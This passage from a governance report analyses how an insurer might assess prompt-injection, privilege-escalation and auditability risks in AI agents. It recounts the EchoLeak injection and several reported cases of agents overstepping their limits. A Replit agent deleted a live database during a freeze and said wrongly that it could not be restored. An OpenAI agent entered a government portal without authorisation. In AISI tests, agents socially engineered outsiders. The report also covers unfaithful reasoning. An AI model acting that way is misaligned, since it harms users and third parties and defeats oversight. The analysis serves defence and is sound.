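No real system needs all of those. The research agent has three capabilities, which make three pairs and one triple. The insurer's seven make 21 pairs and 35 triples, which a determined analyst could review in a day or two. Most of the combinations would be uninteresting, such as planning with conversation.

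Even then, the analyst might overlook the leak of bank details. ARC's file and data management capability covers both opening a stranger's invoice and looking up a customer's account, so two of the conditions for the leak fall under one capability. The analyst would have to notice that some of the files come from people the insurer has no reason to trust. None of the thirteen capabilities covers who wrote the material an agent reads, although authorship matters more for prompt injection than most of the capabilities do.

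Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* deals with this by replacing the long list with three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The rule builds on the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, explains that an agent with all three is open to data theft through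 prompt injection. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's and would also cover a payment.

The claims agent breaks the Rule of Two because it reads outside mail, has access to customer records, and can send emails and payment requests. It needs the mail to receive claims and the records to check policies, so the insurer can only restrict its power to act. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with human approval. A clerk would then send the emails and payment requests that the agent drafts, and the insurer would lose part of the saving it bought the agent for.

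Splitting the work between two agents might preserve more of it. One agent could read the invoice and copy out the policy number, the amount and the bank account. A second agent, with access to records and payments, would receive only those fields, so a sentence claiming that a manager has approved the payment would not reach it. A wrong value in one of those fields would still get through, so the insurer would have to check the account number separately. The split also fails if the first agent passes on a free-text description of the damage, because the second agent would then be reading untrusted text and would have all three properties.

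The rule treats some dangerous pairs of properties as safe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". Suppose the insurer had an agent that read messages from the public and updated a web page of advice on storm damage. It would hold no private data and have no access to sensitive systems, but a stranger could still get it to post a fraudster's telephone number as the claims line. Untrusted input and the power to act can do real damage without the third property, and an insurer that relied on the diagram would not look for that risk.

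Memory creates another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday, a hidden instruction in outside mail could lead the claims agent to note that a certain repair firm needs no checks. On Tuesday, an agent with the same memory might process payments without reading any outside mail. It would satisfy the rule while still acting on the attacker's instruction. The insurer would have to treat notes made from outside mail as untrusted input too.

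The rule covers only prompt injection, so it also doesn't address the plumber's misread invoice or the refused claim. Other combinations need their own rules, and ARC already has one, though it doesn't call it a rule. Its controls for agents that write code include a requirement to run the code in isolation, with network access blocked by default. This separates code execution from internet access, so a bad program is less likely to reach anything outside. The insurer could add a rule that an agent that reads outside mail may not change a customer's bank details.

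The insurer has to know how data moves between its agents to decide which rules it needs. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which analysts map an agent's workflows and follow untrusted data through them. For the claims agent, the map would show text from an invoice reaching the payments agent, a path that appears in neither agent's list of capabilities. But taint tracing is part of threat modelling, the specialist work that Khoo and colleagues wanted to spare ordinary developers. The simple form works for simple agents, but the insurer probably needs the specialists as well for an agent that reads mail from strangers and moves money.

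### Whether the method works

Khoo and colleagues leave empirical testing of ARC's risks and controls to future work, and describe its support as conceptual, with worked examples. They compare ARC with three other approaches, including an OWASP threat guide and Google's principles for secure agents, and find no formal evaluation of those either. Requiring a study or a real case behind each risk offers some protection against fanciful entries. That evidence shows a failure can happen, but not whether the suggested controls prevent it.

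ARC has official support. IMDA adapted its diagram of an agent's components partly from ARC, and Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI* reports that the national framework refers organisations to ARC for sample controls. ARC and the national framework both come from the Singapore government, so this support suggests that officials there find ARC usable, but it is weak evidence that ARC reduces harm.

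Khan and colleagues also present a validation plan without results, but parts of it would suit ARC. They propose running 50 to 100 test scenarios against an agent and measuring, among other things, the share of prompt injections it blocks and how often it acts on something the model made up. The insurer could send the claims agent the same hostile invoices before and after adding ARC's controls, and count how many get through each time.

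That would test the controls, but the classification needs a separate test because its value depends on different people reaching the same answer. The insurer could give two teams the same description of the claims agent and see whether they tick the same capabilities and score the same risks above the threshold. It could also check how many of its incidents from one year had an entry in the register beforehand.

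## Whether existing access controls stop privilege escalation by agents

Access control is the part of ISO 27001, the NIST framework and SOC 2 that fits agents best, since all three already cover software accounts as well as people's. Privilege escalation should therefore be the agent risk that existing controls are most likely to handle. How well they work depends on how the agent came to exceed its authority.

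An outsider can use the agent's valid access to do harm. In the leak of bank details, the claims agent uses its own accounts to follow instructions in a stranger's email.

An agent can also misuse access that the organisation properly gave it. Suppose the insurer asks the claims agent to close duplicate claims and gives it permission to do so. The agent mistakenly treats claims for two separate burst pipes in the same street as duplicates and closes the second. No attacker is involved, and the agent stays within its permissions.

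An agent can exceed the access it was given even when no attacker is involved. Suppose an agent is processing an insurance claim for a burst pipe, and the database blocks its query about the flat below. The agent then finds an administrator's key in a shared folder and uses it to finish the claim.

As with NIST's control incidents, the insurer would withdraw an agent that used the key on its own initiative. For a wrongly closed claim, it would only need to reopen the claim and define the task more clearly. If a register files all three mechanisms as "access control failure", readers can't tell which response they need.

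### What a permission check tests

A database's rules allow or refuse a request based on which account sent it, what action it requests and which record it concerns. When the claims agent handles a genuine claim, the database receives a request from the agent's account to read policy 4471. The database can receive exactly the same request when a hidden instruction has redirected the agent to steal data. A rule that depends only on those three facts cannot block the theft without also blocking the genuine claim.

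The insurer authorised the agent to read the record so that it could assess a claim, but the rule specifies only the permission, not the purpose. To distinguish a request made for a claim from one made for theft, the insurer must also check something else, such as whether a claim is open or who wrote the text that prompted the request. Otherwise, it must remove another permission the theft depends on, such as permission to email anyone.

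Existing access controls don't stop people or agents from misusing access they have been granted. A clerk who can open every record can look up a neighbour's. Employers rely on training, the clerk's fear of dismissal and the time it takes to copy records by hand to limit such misuse, but none of these does much to restrain an agent.

### Where the agent's access comes from

The claims agent could get its access in several ways, and each creates its own opening for escalation.

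| Source of access | What it means for the claims agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | It uses the same database account as the nightly billing program | It can open everything that billing can, and the log doesn't show which program did so |
| Inherited user permissions | It works with the permissions of the clerk who started it | It can open every file the clerk can, including files unrelated to the claim |
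| Over-broad token | It presents a token, a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password, which is valid for every customer's record | Anyone who steals the token or redirects the agent can reach every customer |
| Delegation chain | It asks the payments agent to act | The payments agent uses its own permissions, whatever the claims agent was allowed to do |

Giving an agent its own account makes the log clearer, but it can also let anyone who can talk to the agent use its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an update agent that can write to files across a company's devices. An insider without IT privileges asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it, destroying evidence that the insider had no right to touch.

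If the agent had been given only the insider's permissions, it could not have deleted the logs. But most employees can open far more than any single task requires, and an agent that inherits their permissions can too.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes allowing an action only if every party's permissions allow it. In the simplest version, an agent may take only actions that the user is allowed to take, that the agent itself is allowed to take, and that the task needs. The full version adds conditions on data, memory, spending and human approval. When one agent calls another, the set of permitted actions can shrink but never grow.

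Applied strictly, this rule would stop all of the insurer's payments, because the claims agent that passes on the requests has no permission to pay anyone. The insurer would have to give the claims agent a conditional right to pay, usable only through the payments agent. For instance, the right could be limited to £2,000 on an open claim and to bank accounts already on file. These conditions would take some work to define, but they would stop the fraudulent repair invoice, because it names a new account.

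### EchoLeak and borrowed access

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and company files. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email that contained instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email alongside internal documents, follow the instructions and send confidential text to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything.

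The attack could have reached whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including email, chats and stored files. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence of a possible attack on a widely used product rather than of actual losses.

The permission checks offered no protection because Copilot was reading files the employee was allowed to read. Narrower permissions would have reduced the amount of data at risk but would not have stopped the leak. Copilot lacked a reliable barrier between outsiders' text and internal documents, and another between its answers and the open internet. Microsoft had filters for both, but Aim Labs bypassed them.

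A reviewer listing Copilot's capabilities could easily have missed the danger. The leak did not depend on any tool for sending email, so the reviewer might have concluded that Copilot read outside mail and private files but could not communicate externally, a combination that Meta's Rule of Two allows. Data could leave the company through the way the software displayed answers, which few people would think of as a capability.

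### The Replit deletion and misused access

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. Lemkin, who described the episode publicly as it happened, said the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

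The agent needed database access to build the application, so it was normal for it to have an account. The problem was that it could change both the version under development and the live one. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the database had no rule against deletion during a freeze. A manager can usually rely on a human developer to follow an instruction to stop work, but with an agent the insurer would also have to withdraw the permission.

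Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent while preventing it from changing anything. Both are familiar precautions. Software teams have kept test systems away from live data for decades because human developers also delete tables by mistake.

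### The Medicare portal and access nobody gave

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website without permission. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, to research public spending on health in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

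OpenAI later told the agency that runs the portal that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. In a statement reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

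It is less clear whether the agent broke through a control or found none. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to an address that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI's email to the agency, later made public, describes the agent doing more than reading an open page. The two accounts could both be true, because a server that requires no password may also have a flaw that lets visitors run instructions on it.

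In both accounts, the portal lacked a control that any security framework would call for, either a login or a software fix. OpenAI also had no control that stopped its agent from looking for another way in after a refusal. No one noticed at the time. OpenAI found the episode in August, when it reviewed billions of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. Australia's prime minister said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed it.

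OpenAI has since added live monitoring. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports testimony by Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, that an alarm now sounds if a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said the alarm had allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The agent had still gained access, although 48 hours is far quicker than twelve weeks.

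### Nineteen actions in the UK's tests

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed another case, in which agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

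| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented harm.

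AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Customers could not buy these configurations. In some runs, a mistake in the task wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. This mistake does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

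An insurer cannot use 10 in 122 as a likelihood in its risk register. The runs were not independent, since most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. The rate also doesn't carry over to the claims agent, which does routine work and has no open internet access. The figures do show that a model can attack outsiders without being told to, which an insurer might otherwise have dismissed as speculation.

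AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it to approach strangers, without breaking out of their test environment. As with the claims agent's database query, the permission covered the action but not the purpose. AISI already restricted network access in detail in all its other evaluations, but not in this one. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

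AISI notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access), because it had not seemed necessary. The Replit case suggests that such an instruction would have been a weak safeguard, since Lemkin's agent deleted the database despite his explicit instruction.

### What shorter and narrower credentials change

The usual remedy for excessive access is a credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this in place of permanent keys. For high-impact actions, it recommends just-in-time credentials, which the system issues only when needed. The insurer's overlay for AC-6 already ends the agent's access when a claim closes. If the token also expired then, a thief who copied it the next day could not use it.

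Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but they do much less against hidden instructions, which reach the agent as part of its task. If an agent reads a hostile email while its token is valid, it can follow the email's instructions within seconds.

Even when an agent's credentials are limited to a single task, an outsider may be able to choose that task. Suppose a fraudster emails a claim that quotes another customer's policy number. The insurer's system opens a claim on that policy and issues the agent a token for the victim's record. The same email contains a hidden instruction for the agent to reply with the bank details on file. The agent can access those details because the token, though as narrow as the insurer could make it, covers the victim's record.

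The insurer could prevent that leak by using software outside the model to block replies to any address except the one already on file for the policy. The bank details would then go to their owner, even though the agent could still read the record. This would inconvenience customers who have changed their email address, because they would have to prove their identity some other way.

Human approval helps most with actions that are rare and hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate gives deleting critical records and resetting systems as examples, and says that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. An approval step enforced by the database would probably have saved Lemkin's records. Approval would not have helped with EchoLeak, where Copilot answered an employee's question and there was no separate action to approve. The Medicare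 agent worked through web requests, and an agent doing research makes too many of those for anyone to review each one.

### Experiments with stricter limits

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called CaMeL that adds the origin of data to the permission check. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails and other outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies the organisation's rules before every action. For example, a rule could block a payment to an account number because the software had recorded that the number came from an invoice.

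"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" tests CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, with 629 tests in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, against 84 per cent for an agent with no defence, a drop of about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent could do. Developers have since replaced the models in that test, so the completion rates are probably out of date. The protection should be less affected by the change of models, because it does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

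The design assumes that the request comes from someone the organisation trusts, as when an employee asks an assistant to sort her inbox. The claims agent handles requests from strangers, so the insurer would have to write the plan itself. It could do that for burst-pipe claims but would struggle with an unusual claim, where the next step depends on the customer's letter, because the planning model is never given the letter.

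In their own approach, Tripathi and colleagues use software to check every proposed action against the combined permissions. They report that it intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that broke the policy, while the agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. The software could intervene by refusing an action, sending it to a person for approval or removing sensitive text from the output.

The 5.2 per cent of violations that went through are still a concern for an insurer, because a fraudster can send as many emails as he likes. If each attempt independently had a 5.2 per cent chance of success, thirteen attempts would give him about an even chance of at least one success. This is only a rough guide to the effect of repeated attempts, because real attempts would not be independent and many of the violations in the evaluation may not have been attacks.

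The larger problem is how the evaluation defines a violation. Tripathi and colleagues test their system mainly against its own policy rules rather than a public set of attacks such as AgentDojo. If the policy lets the claims agent email a customer's details to any address, an attacker who hijacks the agent can have the details sent to himself without breaking a rule, and the evaluation won't count this as a failure. The score therefore measures how well the software enforces the policy, and the insurer still has to write a policy that forbids this kind of theft.

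### Which cases need a new category

ISO 27001 already has a control that covers the Replit deletion. Control A.8.31 separates development, test and production systems, and an agent confined to a test database cannot delete live records. A company that suffered the same loss today would have failed to apply this control, so the incident does not call for a new one.

EchoLeak also fits an existing category, AC-4 in NIST's control catalogue, though most security teams would try a different one first. AC-4 governs where information may flow and is separate from the controls on who may open it. It could cover both the outside email and the leaking answer if it were applied to the text that enters and leaves the model. Organisations are more used to applying it to networks, and an auditor might accept a well-configured firewall as proof of compliance. Like the general requirement for security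 testing, AC-4 would help only if somebody tested it with hidden instructions.

Conventional controls would have helped in both the AISI and Medicare cases, but they would have been harder to apply in the Medicare case. Detailed network restrictions would probably have prevented most of what happened in AISI's tests, but limiting an agent to a fixed list of websites would defeat the purpose of research on public spending. The portal's owner could have stopped the intrusion with ordinary security, but OpenAI does not control the security of third-party portals.

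Existing frameworks don't prompt organisations to look for this problem. An access review starts from the accounts and permissions that an organisation has issued. OpenAI's agent used no account on the Medicare portal, so even a flawless review of its credentials would have found nothing wrong. Risk registers also tend to describe attacks on the organisation's own systems, but in this case the organisation's software attacked someone else's. Adding a register entry for an agent that exceeds its scope with no attacker involved would give someone the job of limiting which systems it can access and monitoring what it does there.

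Such an entry needs a careful definition. Australia's government has said it will require AI companies to report immediately when a model acts out of control, but Infobae notes that the announcement does not define "out of control". The insurer could define its entry as an action that nobody told the agent to take, which is the test for a control incident, and that the agent's permissions were not meant to allow. Its claims agent would score low for likelihood, and an agent that searches the open web would score higher.

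Instead of adding three new headings for the board, the insurer could record the mechanism (borrowed access, misused access or exceeded scope) in an extra field beside the existing category, as it would record OWASP's entries. If the claims agent did use the administrator's key, the security team would have to suspend the agent, remove the key from the shared folder and find out who else had been able to use it.

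## Whether an organisation can audit an agent's reasoning

To fill in that extra field, an investigator has to find out what led the agent to act. Payments with different causes may look identical in the accounts. The investigator has to work from whatever the insurer recorded at the time, which may include the agent's own explanation.

### Three questions about one payment

Suppose an auditor is investigating the insurer's £12,000 payment for a £1,200 repair. She wants to know what the agents did, on whose authority, and why.

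| Record | What it might show | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The claims agent opened the invoice at 10:42 and requested £12,000 at 10:43; the payments agent released the money at 10:44 | What |
| Identity and delegation record | The claims agent used its own account, on an open claim, with permission to request payments | Under whose authority |
| Inputs and retrieved documents | The invoice text that reached the model, the policy terms and any notes from memory | Why, in part |
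| Versions of the model and instructions | Whether anyone had changed either of them that week | Why, in part |
| Stated reasoning | "Invoice total is £12,000, within the policy limit" | Why, if the statement is accurate |

The auditor can answer the first two questions with ordinary software, because every query and payment request passes through a program that can record it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists fields for a delegation record, including the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions used, the outcome and the larger task the request belongs to. With that last field, the auditor can trace the payment back to one policyholder's claim. Many organisations may not have such records yet. *Right to History* (2026) argues that researchers and companies have built tools that limit agents, but not tools that produce lasting evidence an outsider could verify.

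The saved inputs can sometimes also answer the third question. If the plumber's invoice was a scan, text-recognition software converted it before the model read it. If the saved text reads "12,000", the conversion failed and a better model would not have helped. If it reads "1,200", the model made the mistake. The original scan doesn't show which happened, so the insurer has to keep the text that the model received. For documents that an agent looks up, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends recording what entered the model's context rather than everything the agent could have searched.

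Inputs are much less help in explaining why the burst-pipe claim was refused. The model received the policyholder's address, the description of the damage and the policy terms, and the log doesn't show which of them affected the decision.

### Whether to rely on the agent's explanation

McKinsey recommends that logs include agents' intermediate reasoning, to support audits and help find the root causes of failures. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar "decision journal" that records reasoning, policy conditions, sources and any human overrides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would add the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions.

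Software can log that a surveyor's letter reached the model. How much the letter influenced the decision is harder to record, because a log can only repeat what the model wrote about it.

For this reason, some researchers put little weight on stated reasoning. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call it unreliable for monitoring and prefer to test how decisions change when the inputs change. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) asks which records could make agents accountable "without requiring full model interpretability". Under the strictest version of this view, the insurer would base its assurance on actions, permissions and outcomes. It would check that the payment matched the invoice and ignore the agent's stated reasoning.

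Few people would discard an agent's reasoning, so the disagreement is mostly about how much it proves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring agents' reasoning and flagging any mismatch between what the agents say they intend and what they do. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a way to find such mismatches. The agent writes its own account while three separate programs capture its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program then compares the two records and scores how well they agree.

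If the claims agent wrote that it had checked the policy but never opened it, this comparison would expose the false statement. If the agent did open the policy, the insurer still wouldn't know whether the policy affected the decision.

### Studies of written reasoning

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models disclose what influences them. They gave two models multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39 per cent.

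Young ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

These figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8 per cent in the second. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the test of acknowledgement was looser and the model itself may have changed. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. An insurer therefore can't use a percentage from either study as the reliability of its own agent's explanations.

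Models also acknowledged some types of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5 per cent of hints that said the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The second method gave higher figures for both types but ranked them the same way. The two methods gave very different figures for hints that cited a professor's opinion, at 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The result for earlier answers is more worrying for an insurer, because an agent with a memory may hold notes on how it decided similar claims.

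Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answers. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning mentioned the hint, against 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompts asked the models to select one answer, so some answers may just have been brief. Either way, the short reason that an agent writes in a claim file probably leaves out more than its longer reasoning does. An insurer that rents its agent should ask the vendor whether it will receive the longer reasoning or only the short reason.

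Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, which are more like insurance claims than multiple-choice questions are. For the loans, they used 2,500 synthetic applications and made two versions of each that differed in one respect, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

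The researchers also found that two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, usually without citing tone as a reason. An AI claims agent with the same tendency could treat policyholders unfairly when they write in a hurry, as many do during an emergency such as a leaking ceiling.

Arcuschin and colleagues set out to find influences that models leave out, so the 12.4 per cent figure doesn't describe the models' reasoning in general. The models openly discussed many other factors. A language model wrote the paired versions and may sometimes have changed more than intended. The tested models date from 2025, and none was working as an agent with tools.

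Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to reach the answer, and other research which found that a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent's reasoning about a leak that damages several flats might therefore be more useful than its reasoning about a routine refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even reasoning a model needs may omit something that influenced the model. Newer models will not necessarily be easier to audit. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

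The insurer should therefore give more weight to incriminating reasoning than to innocent reasoning. If the agent wrote that it was paying because of a statement in the invoice that a manager had approved, the investigator has a strong lead and can check it against the invoice. If the agent gave a respectable reason for refusing a claim, such as gradual damage, she has learned much less, because it might have written the same thing whatever caused the refusal.

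### Rerunning the decision

The auditor could also give the agent the same claim again, but the result may differ. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give three reasons for this. Models choose their words partly at random, so a borderline claim may be approved one time and rejected the next. The material in the model's context may have changed, for instance because the agent has added notes to its memory. The outside world may have changed too, for example if the policyholder has since made another claim. Apart from these three reasons, the provider may have updated the model.

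With good records, the insurer can remove some of these differences by supplying the saved inputs, replaying the database's original responses and using the original version of the model, if the provider still offers it. It should also disconnect the mailbox and the payment system, because the test might otherwise pay the plumber again. The agent's decisions can still vary randomly between replays. If it refuses the claim in 13 of 20, the auditor learns that the claim was borderline, but not what led to the original decision.

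Paired tests are a better way to find a pattern. Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 past claims and makes two versions of each that differ only in the address, one in area A and one in area B. The agent treats both versions alike in 910 pairs, pays only the area A claim in 60, and pays only the area B claim in 30. If the address made no difference, those 90 pairs should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about twice in a thousand such tests, so the address probably matters.

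Arcuschin and colleagues use the same statistical method, McNemar's test, with stricter thresholds because they test many factors at once. They repeated their loan search five times on one model and found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency in four of the five runs, so the broad pattern was fairly stable. The method can only find influences that a person or model has proposed for testing.

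A paired test also describes the agent's decisions as a whole, so it can show that addresses affect them but not that the address decided this woman's claim. Her best remedy may be for a clerk to decide the claim afresh and give his own reasons. An insurer with EU customers may need that procedure anyway because, as McKinsey notes, Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation lets people refuse decisions based solely on automated processing.

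### The cost of keeping everything

Logs complete enough for a replay are a second store of customers' data, and they undermine the limit on the claims agent's access. The agent can open only one record at a time, but anyone who can search the full log can read about every customer whose claim the agent has handled.

Khoo and colleagues encounter a related conflict. Two of ARC's compulsory controls are to log everything the model reads and writes, and to get a binding agreement that the model's provider will log nothing. The insurer can do both by keeping the only copy of the logs. But if its logging fails for a day, the provider will have no copy to fill the gap.

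The insurer also has to protect the log from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The Singapore Consensus calls for tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration. One way to build them is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry. This makes it awkward to delete a customer's details later, because the next entry's fingerprint can't be checked once the entry before it is gone. The insurer can avoid this problem by storing the personal text separately and keeping only its fingerprint in the log.

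Storing an agent's reasoning is a smaller problem than finding anything in it. In Young's tests, the typical reasoning for one multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (word fragments), depending on the model. A claim that took ten steps of similar length would produce about 8,000 to 38,000 tokens. That much text takes up little disk space, but nobody will read it for every claim. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it harder to pick out what matters.

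A reasonable compromise would be to keep a searchable record of actions and permissions for as long as the claim file. The insurer could keep the full inputs and reasoning for a shorter time and let only named investigators open them. The shorter period still has to allow for late complaints. If the insurer deletes the inputs after 90 days and the policyholder complains after six months, the insurer can show that the agent refused her claim but not what the agent had read.

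### A risk of its own, or a condition of other risks

The six agencies divide their accountability category into three parts. The first covers opaque actions and processes, including long chains of delegation that operators can't see. The second, visibility, covers agents that work faster than people can monitor and tools that act outside the monitored system. The third, accuracy, covers a model's tendency to invent plausible answers. It doesn't really belong with the others, because an invented policy term can cause a wrong payment however good the logs are. An insurer that adopted the whole category would file some payment errors alongside missing records.

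ARC's register also lists the inability to audit a failure and delayed detection as separate risks. Each risk in the register must lead to a hazard, but a missing record does not usually cause one by itself. It makes other failures harder to find or fix.

The insurer could instead treat opaque reasoning as a condition that worsens risks already in its register. The table shows both approaches, with invented scores.

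| | Opaque reasoning as a separate risk | Opaque reasoning as a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry | The insurer cannot explain the claims agent's decisions | Overpayment of a claim; wrongful refusal of a claim |
| Category | Accountability, a new heading | Payment error; unfair treatment of customers |
| Effect on scores | Impact 3, likelihood 4, exposure 12 | Overpayment rises from 6 to 9 because errors continue for longer; wrongful refusal rises from 9 to 12 because the insurer cannot find and correct the cause |
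| Main advantage | Someone owns the problem and has a budget for it | The scores relate to actual losses |
| Main weakness | The board may count the same loss twice | Nobody may take charge of the logs |

Detection time should have its own field under the second approach, because it can matter more than how often the agent makes mistakes. If the agent overpays by £10,800 once a week, an insurer loses £21,600 if it notices after two weeks and £129,600 if it notices after twelve.

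The second approach is better for most purposes because it follows ORX's separation of events from causes and control failures, and it shows managers what better records would save. The insurer can manage the approach's weakness by putting one person in charge of the logs for all its agents.

The exception is a decision that the insurer has to justify to someone else. If a regulator asks why it refused the burst-pipe claim and the insurer can't say, it might face a penalty or have to pay the claim, even if the refusal was correct. That loss deserves its own entry in the taxonomy, such as "unable to give a policyholder or regulator a supported reason for a decision". The agent's written explanation would not be enough support by itself. The insurer would need evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a clerk's own review of the claim.

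## Whether one organisation can manage risks between agents

A register with one entry per agent has no suitable place for the insurer's £12,000 payment. The claims agent's entry might cover misread invoices, which do little harm if someone catches them. The payments agent's entry might cover payments above the policy limit, but £12,000 was below it. The owners of both entries could reasonably have rated their risks as low. The loss arose because the payments agent accepted the claims agent's figure, and nobody owned that step.

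In an August 2026 report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues argue that nobody can divide failures like this among individual agents, so an organisation has to govern the system those agents form. McKinsey's cross-agent drivers reflect the same concern. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which followed a workshop with the Brookings Institution, argues more broadly that current risk management frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks.

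That seems too strong for agents inside one company. NIST already advises risk managers to record chains of events, and Reid and colleagues accept that separation of duties, audit trails and supplier checks carry over from human organisations. The new problems, in their view, are that agents act faster than people can intervene, that a company may run many copies with the same flaw, and that the threat of dismissal doesn't deter agents. They are more concerned about agents that belong to different organisations, where they say failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

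### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the insurer does with its claims and payments agents. This can include an agent rented from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the customer as jointly running one agent.

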